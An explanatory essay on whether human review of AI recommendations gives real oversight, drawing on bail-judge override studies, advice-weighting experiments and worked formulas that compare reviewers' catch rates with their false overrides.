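# Does human review of AI recommendations amount to real oversight?

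## What a human review step is, and when it counts as oversight

In human review of AI recommendations, an AI system proposes a decision and a person accepts, changes or rejects it before it takes effect. Courts use it for bail decisions, hospitals for reading scans, and immigration offices for deciding whom to remove from the country. The reviewer usually counts as the safeguard because they can notice when the system gets a case wrong. Legislators have relied on the same idea, most prominently in the European Union's AI Act. Whether it works depends on what reviewers do with the recommendations, which researchers can measure.

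Bail hearings in one large mid-Atlantic US city are a simple example of human review. After an arrest, an algorithm scores the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again while awaiting trial, and it recommends release or detention. A judge sees the score and the recommendation, along with facts the algorithm does not use, such as the details of the current charge, and decides whether the defendant goes home or stays in jail.

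The judge is the reviewer in this pipeline, and an override is any decision that departs from the recommendation. The AI accuracy, p, is the share of recommendations that are right. The reviewer's unaided judgement is what he or she would have decided without seeing the recommendation, and its accuracy is q. Once the judge has seen the recommendation, nobody can observe what he or she would have decided without it, so estimating q requires other evidence, such as an experiment in which some people never see the recommendation.

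### Having the power to overrule, and using it well

People often describe such a pipeline as having a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) distinguishes several origins of the phrase. In aviation, the human is there to prevent unintended harm; in the debate about autonomous weapons, to authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, to provide responses for further training. A company that says it has a human in the loop may mean any of these. *Humanwashing* (2026) points out that when a regulation exempts systems in which a human plays a role, developers have an incentive to claim a human role without specifying what it is.

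Even when the reviewer can approve or reject recommendations, "human review" can mean having the formal power to overrule them, actually overruling them, or overruling them in the right cases. Only the last protects the defendant, and a reviewer can have the power to overrule, and even use it often, without using it in the right cases.

If a reviewer may overrule the AI but never does, the final decisions are the AI's decisions and are right just as often, so the review adds only a delay and a signature. The nearest real example comes from military targeting. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) relays accounts from Human Rights Watch and others of officers who approved a targeting system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic, without examining or understanding how the system had classified its targets. The officers could refuse, but twenty seconds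 is enough to check perhaps one fact, and they would miss any other kind of error. The accounts are second-hand and don't include a count of refusals, so they show that officers had little basis for overruling the system, but not that they never overruled it.

Reviewers can also have the formal power to reject a recommendation under a procedure that makes rejecting it more work than accepting it. The UK Home Office has an algorithm, IPIC, that recommends action in immigration cases, including deportations. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training materials and objects that officials have to explain their decision when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. According to a document from the ICO, the UK's information regulator, the Home Office says that staff are free to accept or reject recommendations, that they have no targets for either, and that managers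 encourage them to reject a recommendation when the action is inappropriate. Both accounts can be true, since officials who are free to reject a recommendation may still be influenced by the extra paperwork.

A reviewer who often overrules the algorithm does not necessarily provide real oversight, as the bail judges show. Between October 2016 and March 2020, they overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a digest from NBER, the US economics research bureau. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), the study behind the digest, evaluated the quality of those overrides.

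It is hard to tell whether a judge's overrides improve on the algorithm's recommendations, because if a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have turned up in court. To get around this, Angelova and colleagues used the fact that cases reached judges more or less at random, and that some judges released far more people than others. They extrapolated from the misconduct observed under different judges to estimate how much would have followed if everyone below a given risk score had been released. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a judge who overrides only because she is generally more lenient isn't counted as predicting worse than the algorithm.

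On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better with their overrides than they would have by flipping a coin. Angelova and colleagues found that good and bad judges overrode at similar rates, in similar parts of the risk range, and for defendants who looked alike in the data. The two groups of judges seem to have differed in how they handled information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges put too much weight on things like an out-of-state address, and they detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had committed a serious violent offence. The researchers say their evidence about why the judges differed is only suggestive. The findings also rest on an extrapolation, though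 the main result held up under several ways of extrapolating and several definitions of misconduct.

Overriding an AI at random lowers accuracy when the AI is usually right. Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and a reviewer overrides one recommendation in ten without regard to its merits. Of the 100 overrides, about 90 will reverse correct recommendations and 10 will reverse wrong ones, leaving about 820 right decisions instead of 900. An auditor who looked only at the override log would think the reviewer was exercising independent judgment.

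### What a reviewer needs

Neither the power to overrule nor the habit of overruling is enough for real oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the most developed account of what is enough. It treats oversight as mainly a way to reduce risk and sets out what a person must have in order to reduce it.

The person needs causal power, meaning that their action can change the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a stop button that doesn't work or an override that the organisation ignores by default. For a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the reviewer can disregard the ranking and report problems to the supplier. The person also needs epistemic access, meaning sufficient, though not perfect, knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what could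 go wrong and what an intervention would bring about. They need self-control, which is the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion or boredom can remove it. Watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, for example, can be so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Finally, the person must have fitting intentions. A racist who oversees an admissions system might meet every other condition and use the position to push down well-ranked applicants of colour.

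On this account, a person's oversight is effective if and only if all four conditions hold to a degree that suits the context. Sterz and colleagues add that the first three also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A reviewer without real power or knowledge is therefore both a poor safeguard and a poor candidate for blame. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports results consistent with this from an experiment with a simulated drone. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash than participants who had one. These findings concern how people felt, and don't show whether those with a choice were any better at preventing crashes.

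The conditions are useful for identifying what is wrong with a given review step. The targeting officers lacked epistemic access. The Home Office's rule about explanations bears on reviewers' intentions. Sterz and colleagues expect that people who must file a report after an override, and doubt they could justify it, will sometimes let a bad output stand.

Financial incentives can also affect a reviewer's intentions. Since January 2026, a Medicare pilot called WISeR has required advance approval for certain procedures in six US states. Private companies handle the requests, and the government has invited them to use AI. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires a human clinician to review every refusal but says approvals should be automatic wherever possible (*WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*). When approval is automatic, no reviewer sees a request that the software wrongly approves,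 so the review can catch only wrongful refusals. But under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company can earn a payment for a refusal and nothing for an approval, so the clinician works for a company that can lose money when a refusal is reversed. To counter this incentive, CMS audits decisions, cuts payments for inaccurate ones, and takes the payment back if a patient wins on appeal. It is unclear whether these measures outweigh the incentive to refuse. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, describes a March 2026 letter in which CMS told one contractor that its denial patterns raised questions. The released letters do not establish that patients lost care they needed, and Hanson reports no figure for how often clinicians disagreed with the software.

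The four conditions work less well as a measure of success. The bail judges had the power to decide and had the file, and there is no reason to think that most of them were inattentive or had bad intentions. Yet most of them made the outcomes worse. One could reply that they must have lacked sufficient epistemic access, since they evidently couldn't tell which recommendations were wrong, but we would only know to say this after seeing the results. The reply also depends on how much access is sufficient, which Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open.

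*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe. It distinguishes taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and, most demanding, "synergy", in which the reviewer intervenes on wrong outputs but not sound ones, and the pair does better than either would alone. It also treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the reviewer needs cues that something is wrong, has to notice them, and has to interpret them correctly. A reviewer can miss a real error or see one that isn't there, so it takes two numbers to describe their performance. The catch rate, C, is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides. The false override rate, F, is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer overrides. For a reviewer who overrides at random, C and F are equal.

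Gaube and colleagues also spread the work over several layers. A radiologist corrects one patient's report, a system designer watches for a decline in accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer can order retraining. The other layers make a weak review step more tolerable than it would be on its own, but correcting the model later doesn't help a patient whose scan it has already misread.

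*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) suggests, more radically, that approving recommendations is not in itself oversight. If nothing happens until a person approves, that person is a "gate" and part of the decision process. If the system acts by default and a person can stop it or change its course, that person is a "switch" and outside the process. On this view, oversight requires a person at the switch who is prepared and able to intervene, and someone who routinely clicks "approve" on every case is part of the system. The paper accepts that one person can hold both roles, but says that such a person loses some critical distance.

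The distinction between a gate and a switch is useful but easy to overstate. It describes what happens if the reviewer does nothing: a gate holds everything up, and a switch lets everything through. But a gatekeeper who approves by reflex also lets everything through, while one who reads each case and rejects the bad ones seems to be doing what we wanted from an overseer. In either position, whether the review counts as oversight depends on C and F.

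When an AI agent carries out long tasks by itself, there may be no single recommendation to approve. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) imagines the head of a research group whose software secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving each reply would defeat the purpose of having the secretary, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she will miss the harm until it is done. The paper proposes that she set rules and limits in advance, including conditions under which the agent must hand a case back to her, and revise them after inspecting what it did. Fewer cases then reach her, but she still has to review what the agent has done or proposes to do in those cases, and she may miss what is wrong with it.

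### Two tests of success

Two comparisons decide whether a review step has worked. One sets the final decisions against those the AI would have made alone: did the reviewer improve on the machine? The other sets them against the reviewer's unaided judgement: did the machine at least not make the human worse? For yes-or-no decisions the share of final decisions that are right, the joint accuracy, is

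joint accuracy = p(1 − F) + (1 − p)C

where p(1 − F) stands for the right recommendations that the reviewer leaves alone and (1 − p)C for the wrong ones that the reviewer catches. To pass the first test this must exceed p. To pass the second it must be no lower than q.

A review step can easily pass one test and fail the other. Suppose that out of 1,000 cases the AI alone would get 900 right and the reviewer alone 800. If the reviewer corrects 40 of the AI's 100 errors but overturns 90 of its right answers, 850 final decisions are right. That is 50 more than the reviewer would get right alone, but 50 fewer than the AI would. The opposite can happen when the AI is weaker. Suppose the AI alone would get 700 right and the reviewer alone 850. If the reviewer, now inclined to defer to the AI, corrects only 100 of its 300 errors and overturns 20 of its right answers, 780 final decisions are right.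 The review adds 80 right decisions to the AI's total, but the reviewer would have got 70 more right without seeing the recommendations.

Which test matters depends on the alternative being considered. The first matters to a hospital deciding whether to drop the second reader, and the second to a court deciding whether to buy the software. The bail study's main comparison uses the first test, which most of the judges failed. Both tests simplify by counting every error equally. If the 40 errors caught in the first example were fatal and the 90 spoiled answers each wasted a few minutes, the reviewer would be well worth having.

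The reviewer in the first example overrode 130 of 1,000 recommendations. Another reviewer might also override 130, but correct 80 errors and replace only 50 right answers with wrong ones. Then 930 decisions would be right, more than the AI would get right alone. Both reviewers have an override rate of 13%, so we need evidence of which recommendations reviewers override as well as how often they do it.

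## How people weigh outside advice

Psychologists study how advice changes people's judgement by asking them for the same judgement before and after giving them the advice. They have run these experiments since the 1990s, mostly with advice from another person. The results are the best general evidence on how much people change their judgement in response to outside opinions, and whether they change it when they should.

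### The judge-advisor experiment

Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced the judge-advisor design in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. One participant, the "judge", makes the decision, and the "advisor" offers an opinion. In the version most researchers now use, the judge first estimates a number alone, such as the distance between two cities. The experimenter then shows the judge the advisor's estimate, which can come from a person, a group or an algorithm. The judge then gives a second estimate, which can repeat the first, copy the advice or fall anywhere else.

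These numbers give the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge first guesses that Paris and Madrid are 800 km apart, an advisor says 1,200 km, and the judge's final estimate is 900 km. The judge has moved 100 km out of a possible 400, so the weight of advice is 0.25. Ignoring the advice would give 0 and copying it would give 1. When the advice matches the first estimate, the formula divides by zero, so the measure covers only cases where the two differ. A judge who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight, which researchers usually record as zero. This raises the average slightly, but such cases are rare.

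Bailey and colleagues (2023) pooled the results of these experiments in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*. Across 346 effect sizes from 129 datasets, with 17,296 participants, they found an average weight of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). The true average may be a little lower, since the pattern of results suggests that some studies with low weights were not published.

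The weight participants gave to advice depended most on what they believed about the advisor. It averaged 32% when the experimenters' description suggested poor advice, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when it suggested good advice, for example from an expert. Bailey and colleagues conclude that the advisor's actual accuracy had no separate effect. The evidence is thin, because they could determine accuracy for only 35% of the effect sizes and left it out of their combined analysis. If they are right, how a hospital introduces an AI tool to its staff could affect their reliance on it more than the tool's track record does.

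Most judge-advisor experiments involve students, general-knowledge questions and small payments. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) examines a Norwegian television game show in which contestants can win up to 100,000 kroner, about $10,000, by estimating quantities such as how far a cow walks in 24 hours. At three points of their choosing, they can ask for an estimate from family and friends, celebrities in the studio, or viewers in their home town. Across 147 pieces of advice, contestants gave the advice an average weight of 0.58. They had asked for the advice, which reviewers of AI recommendations often haven't. Some also had their advisors in the room, so politeness may have influenced them.

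Doctors also gave advice more weight than the typical student does. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi and colleagues (2022) asked general practitioners to estimate the risk of cancer in realistic but fictional patients, and then showed them the output of a validated risk calculator. The average weight was 0.54. Earlier studies disagree on whether people give more weight to machine or human advice, as Løhre and Halkjelsvik note, so it is unclear whether the doctors would have given a human advisor more weight or less. Weights well below a half are common in the laboratory, but we can't assume them for every review step.

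### How much weight advice deserves

If the judge and the advisor are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight to give the advice is 50%. Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the true distance is 1,000 km and the two estimates are 900 and 1,200, their average is 1,050, which is closer to the truth than either. If both estimates are too high, say 1,100 and 1,200, the average is 1,150, which is closer than 1,200 but not as close as 1,100. The benefit depends on how often the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. On the game show, averaging every first estimate with the advice would have gained the contestants almost nothing.

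When one of the two is more accurate, the best weight shifts towards that person. Bednarik and Schultze (2015) derive it in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, on the assumption that the errors are independent and that neither person systematically guesses too high or too low:

best weight of advice = judge's error variance / (judge's error variance + advisor's error variance)

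Error variance is the average squared error of a person's estimates, so a lower number means greater accuracy. If the judge's error variance is 3 and the advisor's is 1, the best weight of advice is 3/4.

We can also use the formula to work out how much accuracy a judge loses by giving advice a weight of 0.39. The loss is small when the judge and advisor are equally accurate. Always moving 39% of the way to the advice cuts the judge's error variance by about 48%, compared with 50% for always moving halfway. The loss is larger when the advisor is better. If the judge's error variance is 3 and the advisor's is 1, always moving 39% of the way reduces the judge's to about 1.27, while copying the advice would reduce it to 1. Even a weight of 48%, the average for advisors with a good description, is slightly worse than copying. A reviewer who weighed a more accurate AI's advice this way would do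 much better than he or she would unaided, but would still make the AI's answers worse.

Real participants show a similar pattern. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, had 89 people judge which way dots were moving on a screen, with help from seven artificial advisors. The advisors differed in accuracy and in how well their stated confidence matched that accuracy. For each trial, the researchers calculated the best final answer possible with the information the participant had. Participants relied more on better advisors, which on the whole improved their performance, but they still gave their own judgements too much weight. They fell furthest short of the best possible result when the advisor was good.

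### Keeping, copying and averaging

Soll and Larrick (2009) noted that people tend either to choose one of the two estimates outright or to average them, so an average weight of 0.39 does not mean that people usually move 39% of the way. According to Bednarik and Schultze, the judges in Soll and Larrick's four experiments chose outright in close to half of the cases, averaged in about 20%, and gave the two estimates unequal weights in the rest. The doctors' average of 0.54 came from a similar mixture. They kept their first estimate 29% of the time and fully adopted the calculator's 27% of the time.

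Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed several earlier studies and found that responses in each clustered around ignoring the advice, adopting it or compromising. In his model, people first decide which of these to do, which takes little effort. Only those who compromise go on to the harder step of working out how far to move. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied a model of this kind to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a 2026 conference talk. Compromise was the most common response overall and adopting the advice whole was fairly rare, although in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised. These results are compatible with Soll and Larrick's finding, because their figure for choosing combines people who kept their own estimate with people who copied the advisor's.

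The mixture matters because the same average weight can produce very different accuracy. Suppose again that the judge and the adviser are equally good. If the judge always moves 39% of the way toward the advice, the error variance falls by nearly half. If the judge instead ignores the advice in 61% of cases and copies it in 39%, with no idea which estimate is better, the average weight is still 0.39 but the error variance doesn't fall, because each final answer is just one person's estimate.

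Choosing one person's estimate instead of averaging the two helps only when people can tell whose is better. Soll and Larrick compared the two strategies under a range of conditions and were surprised by how often averaging did better. Under Bednarik and Schultze's assumptions, even a judge who knows exactly how accurate each person is, and can only average or choose, should average unless one person's error variance is more than three times the other's. A reviewer who must either release or detain a defendant cannot average, so the decision depends on choosing well.

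### Why people hold on to their own estimates

People tend to give their own estimate too much weight. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting and disagree about its cause. A long-standing explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own estimate but not the advisor's, so their own seems better supported. This would explain why people take more advice when they have few reasons for their own estimate. Bailey and colleagues found that, in studies that described the advisor neutrally, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the number of coins in a jar, and 55% on subjective or uncertain questions, such as stock forecasts.

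Trouche and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*. Participants gave an opinion and later saw it next to another participant's, with a chance to revise. On some questions the experimenters had secretly swapped the two, presenting the participant's own answer as advice and the other person's as the participant's. If people favour their own answers because they had good reasons for them, participants should have moved towards the advice. Instead they favoured whichever answer they believed was theirs. They might have made up reasons for it on the spot, but time pressure, which should make that harder, didn't weaken the preference.

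Overconfidence is an alternative explanation for why people discount advice. In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, Wang and Du (2018) found that people discounted advice when they were confident in their first answer and had little trust in the advice. The game show contestants gave advice less weight if they had won more of the earlier rounds. This may be reasonable, since someone with a good record may need advice less.

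But overconfidence doesn't easily explain why people underweight advice even when they know how accurate they and their advisors are. In one of Zonca and colleagues' two experiments, participants received an explicit description of the advisor's accuracy and their own earlier performance, and still gave their own judgements too much weight. Soll and Mannes (2011) found in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* that participants averaged other people's estimates but often ignored the advice when one of the estimates was their own, even though they had the same feedback about past accuracy in both situations. They concluded that neither people's access to their own reasons nor an inflated view of themselves could adequately explain the difference.

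Trouche and colleagues suggest that discounting advice is a sensible precaution, because other people's interests rarely match our own exactly and favouring what we already believe protects us from being misled. Consistent with this, participants in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis gave advisors they knew nothing about only slightly more weight than advisors described unfavourably. But Zonca and colleagues' advisors were programs with nothing to gain, and participants saw the correct answer after every trial. People might carry their caution over to machines out of habit, but it would no longer protect them from manipulation and would still make their judgments less accurate.

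Forming an estimate may itself be enough to bias how people use advice, since they may anchor on their first number and adjust too little. In *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) asked participants to use other people's opinions to estimate the calories in various foods. One group knew which food was in question and could form an estimate first. The other, "blindfolded" group saw the opinions without knowing the food, so they couldn't form their own view beforehand. The blindfolded group was more accurate in all but one comparison, because they weighed the opinions evenly instead of favouring those that suited a prior view. They were also less confident.

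No single explanation covers all of these results, but the swapped answers and the blindfold experiment both suggest that people discount advice more because they already have an answer than because they know little about the advisor. In the judge-advisor experiment, everyone commits to an answer before receiving advice. Many reviewers see the AI's recommendation before they have formed a view, so the laboratory results may understate how much weight they give it.

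### Advice that is close and advice that is far away

People also weigh advice differently depending on how far it is from their first estimate. In *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments* (Yaniv and Milyavsky, 2007), participants received two, four or eight opinions at once and heavily discounted the ones furthest from their own. They still gained from the advice, but less than they could have.

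Schultze and colleagues (2015) found that people gave little weight to advice when it was very far from their first estimate, but also when it was very close. Their paper, *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, includes an experiment on distances between European capitals. People who receive advice close to their own answer often keep that answer and feel more confident in it. Keeping it makes little difference, because following the advice would barely have changed it.

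People can give distant advice less weight and still move further toward it. A judge who gives a weight of 0.4 to advice 100 km from their own estimate moves 40 km, while a judge who gives a weight of 0.3 to advice 400 km away moves 120 km. Schultze and colleagues found that the absolute adjustment kept growing with distance, so even very surprising advice had some effect.

People's tendency to discount advice that is far from their own estimate is weaker when the advice comes from a machine, at least in two studies. The doctors in Pálfi and colleagues' study discounted a risk calculator only somewhat when it was far from their own estimate. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) reports that some participants trusted a machine less the further its recommendation was from their own estimate, and others trusted it more, but most commonly they averaged the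 two regardless of distance. A large disagreement means that the reviewer or the AI has probably made a large error. Reviewers who follow any fixed rule about distance will be wrong in many of these cases, because the size of the disagreement doesn't show whose error it is.

### When the reviewer knows something the algorithm doesn't

In many of these experiments, the person receiving advice has no information that the advisor lacks, but reviewers of AI recommendations often do. A bail judge hears details of the current charge that the risk score leaves out, and a shop manager may know that a festival is coming to town. The weight a reviewer should give the algorithm therefore varies from case to case, depending on whether the reviewer knows something relevant that it leaves out.

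Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, suspected that people don't adjust the weight in this way. Their hypothesis, "naive advice weighting", is that people take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and use the same weight every time:

final prediction = weight × algorithm's prediction + (1 − weight) × own prediction

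An invented example shows why this goes wrong. Suppose the shop manager tends to overestimate sales by 20 units. In an ordinary week, the algorithm correctly predicts 100 and she predicts 120. In the festival week, the algorithm predicts 100 again because it has no data on festivals. The manager rightly expects the festival to add 60, so with her usual overestimate she predicts 180, and the shop sells 160. If she gives the algorithm a weight of 0.5 in both weeks, her final prediction for the ordinary week is 110, which is too high because she followed the algorithm too little. Her final prediction for the festival week is 140, which is too low because she followed it too much.

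The right weights would have been 1 in the ordinary week and 0.25 in the festival week, so no single weight works for both. If the manager used their average, 0.625, in both weeks, she would predict 107.5 and 130 and be wrong both times, yet anyone who looked only at her average weight would see nothing wrong with it. She should start from the algorithm's prediction each week and change it only to account for information the algorithm lacks, which here means adding 60 for the festival and nothing otherwise.

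Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong tested whether people give an algorithm's predictions a constant weight, regardless of how valuable their own private information is. Participants in the online experiment predicted demand for 20 products and could see the algorithm's predictions. They tended to weight those predictions as hypothesised, following the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't. This raised their prediction error by 20–61%.

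In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it combined them. Prediction error fell by 25%. With the list, people can see what the algorithm has already taken into account. The manager, for example, knows to add the effect of festivals if they aren't on the list, and not to count it twice if they are. The published paper gives the same figures for these two experiments as the 2022 version.

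A third experiment tried to stop people from averaging altogether. It encouraged them to depart from the algorithm's prediction based only on their private information, as the manager should do with the festival. This reduced prediction error by 34%.

These were online participants predicting product demand, and professionals who know their field well may handle private information better. The bail judges give some reason to doubt this, because the weaker judges seemed to differ from the stronger ones in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The remedy may also be harder to apply to some AI systems than to others. An organisation can easily give reviewers the list of inputs for a risk score that uses a dozen facts. There is no such short list for a language model that is given a whole case file, and a reviewer can't assume that the model used a fact just because it was in the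 file.

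## From advice weight to override rates and errors caught

The weight of advice measures how far people move their estimate towards a recommended number, but many reviewers can only say yes or no. For these reviewers, we need to know how often they override the AI, how many of its errors they catch, and how many correct recommendations they reject. We can estimate these from the AI's accuracy, the reviewer's accuracy without the AI, and what the reviewer does when their own judgement differs from the AI's.

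### A first estimate

Suppose that a reviewer forms an unaided judgement before seeing the recommendation, and never overrides a recommendation that matches it. Overrides then happen only when the two disagree and the reviewer keeps his or her own answer. The switching share, s, is the share of disagreements in which the reviewer ends with the AI's answer, so

override rate = share of cases where they disagree × (1 − s)

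Suppose also that the AI is right in 90% of cases and the reviewer alone in 80%. Their errors are independent, which means that the reviewer does as well on the cases the AI gets wrong as on any others. Out of 1,000 cases we would expect:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right unaided | 720 | 80 |
| Reviewer wrong unaided | 180 | 20 |

With only two possible answers, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, which happens in 260 cases.

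We still need a value for s. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that researchers measure switching when answers are discrete and the weight of advice when they lie on a continuous scale. On a yes-or-no question, a person who disagrees with the advice either switches fully or not at all, so the average weight would equal the share who switch. If we use the pooled average weight of 0.39 as a stand-in for s, the override rate is 0.26 × (1 − 0.39), or about 16%.

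The catch rate and the false override rate follow in the same way. The reviewer disagrees with a wrong recommendation when his or her own answer is right, and with a right recommendation when it is wrong:

C = q(1 − s) = 0.8 × 0.61 = 0.488

F = (1 − q)(1 − s) = 0.2 × 0.61 = 0.122

This reviewer catches about 49 of the AI's 100 errors but changes about 110 of its 900 right answers to wrong ones. Their joint accuracy is 0.839, better than the reviewer's 0.8 alone but worse than the AI's 0.9 alone.

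The 0.39 is a rough stand-in because it comes mostly from people who could move part of the way toward the advice. If 39% of them copied the advice and the rest ignored it, 39% would presumably also switch on a yes-or-no question. If everyone moved 39% of the way, they would all still be closer to their own answer, and perhaps none would switch.

Direct measurements suggest a somewhat lower figure. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 yes-or-no judgements on matters such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and rearrest. People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. In those cases, they adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong, or about 29% overall. With s at 0.29, the override rate in our example would be about 18%.

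### A reviewer who switches at a constant rate

In the first estimate, s was the same whether the AI was right or wrong. Whenever that is so, the joint accuracy simplifies to

joint accuracy = sp + (1 − s)q

The reviewer's accuracy is the same as if they tossed a weighted coin in every case to decide whose answer to use. The toss makes no difference when the reviewer and the AI agree, and when they disagree, the AI's answer is used with probability s, regardless of who is right. With our numbers, the accuracy is 0.39 × 0.9 + 0.61 × 0.8 = 0.839, as before.

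A weighted average of two accuracies can't exceed the higher one, so a reviewer who switches at a constant rate improves on the AI only if their unaided judgments are more accurate than the AI's. If the AI is more accurate, every increase in the switching rate s raises accuracy, and the best such reviewer accepts every recommendation. This holds even if the reviewer and the AI tend to make the same errors. Switching at a constant rate is the yes-or-no counterpart of naive advice weighting, in which people give an algorithm the same weight in every case.

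### What it takes to improve on the AI

A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still improve on it by switching to its answer more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong. Suppose s is 0.8 when the AI is right and 0.2 when it is wrong. Then C = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and F = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The reviewer catches 64 errors and spoils 36 right answers, which raises the joint accuracy to 0.928.

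In general, the errors that the reviewer catches must outnumber the right answers that he or she spoils. That means (1 − p)C must exceed pF, or

C/F > p/(1 − p)

An equivalent condition is that more than half of the overrides are correct. When the AI is right 90% of the time, this requires C/F to exceed 9. The reviewer in the last example meets the condition with a ratio of 16, but the reviewer with a constant switching share fails it because their ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

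In the ten datasets the AI was right 77% of the time, so to beat it, people's catch rate had to be more than about 3.3 times their false override rate. Combining the averages that Berger and colleagues report gives a catch rate of roughly 45% and a false override rate of roughly 18%, a ratio of 2.5. People switched more often when the AI was right, but not by enough to beat it on average. This calculation pools very different tasks, and in some of them people with AI advice outperformed the AI.

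The condition becomes much harder to meet as AI gets better. At 99% accuracy, the AI gives 99 right answers for every error, so C/F must exceed 99. Out of 10,000 recommendations, 9,900 are right and 100 are wrong. The same reviewer, with a ratio of 16, would catch 64 errors but change 396 right answers to wrong ones. Joint accuracy would be about 95.7%, lower than the AI's 99% alone.

Such a review can still be worthwhile if missed errors cost more than false overrides. Leaving aside the cost of the reviewer's time, it pays when

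cost of a missed error / cost of a false override > [p/(1 − p)] / (C/F)

With p at 0.99 and C/F at 16, a missed error must be more than about 6.2 times as bad as a false override. For the reviewer whose C/F is 4, it must be about 25 times as bad.

A missed error and a false override both leave a wrong final decision, but the harm differs when those decisions are wrong in opposite directions. If the AI recommends sending a patient home, a missed error leaves a tumour untreated and a false override leads to a needless biopsy. If the AI recommends the biopsy, the harms are reversed. The calculation therefore has to be done separately for each kind of recommendation. Review may be worthwhile for recommendations to send patients home but not for recommendations to test them.

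### Scores with a cut-off

Some reviewers give a score instead of a yes or no, and a rule turns the score into a decision. Suppose a case counts as high-risk above 50, the reviewer's own estimate is 40, and the AI's is 70. If the reviewer gives the AI's estimate a weight of w, the final score is 40 + 30w, which is above 50 when w is greater than one third.

The pooled average weight was 0.32 for advisors whom experimenters described unfavourably and 0.37 for those they described neutrally. These weights give final scores of 49.6 and 51.1, so changing the description would reverse the decision while moving the score by only 1.5 points.

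The weight at which the AI's side wins is

(cut-off − own estimate) / (AI's estimate − own estimate)

If the reviewer had started from 20 instead of 40, they would have had to give the AI a weight of 0.6 to end up on its side. A reviewer who always gives the AI a weight of 0.39 would therefore switch when starting from 40 but not from 20. So even with a constant weight, the share of cases in which the reviewer switches varies, and it is higher when the AI's score is extreme or the reviewer's own is close to the cut-off. If the AI is also more likely to be right in those cases, averaging gives the reviewer some ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones without consciously trying.

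### When the reviewer and the AI make the same mistakes

Assuming that people and AI make errors independently is generous to human review. A blurred scan is hard for both a radiologist and software to read, and both can be misled by the same document. In Berger and colleagues' data, people working unaided were right in roughly 73% of the cases that the AI got right but only about 57% of the cases that it got wrong.

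Suppose our reviewer is still right in 80% of all cases but in only 50 of the 100 that the AI gets wrong. With s constant at 0.39, the catch rate falls from 49% to about 31%. The override rate also falls, from 16% to 12%, because the reviewer and the AI disagree less often. Joint accuracy stays at 0.839, since the formula for a constant switching share doesn't depend on how errors overlap. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would miss the large drop in errors caught.

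Overlapping errors do lower the accuracy of a reviewer who can tell good recommendations from bad ones. If s is again 0.8 when the AI is right and 0.2 when it is wrong, the reviewer now catches 40 errors and changes 30 right answers to wrong ones. The reviewer's gain over the AI alone falls from 28 correct decisions per 1,000 to 10.

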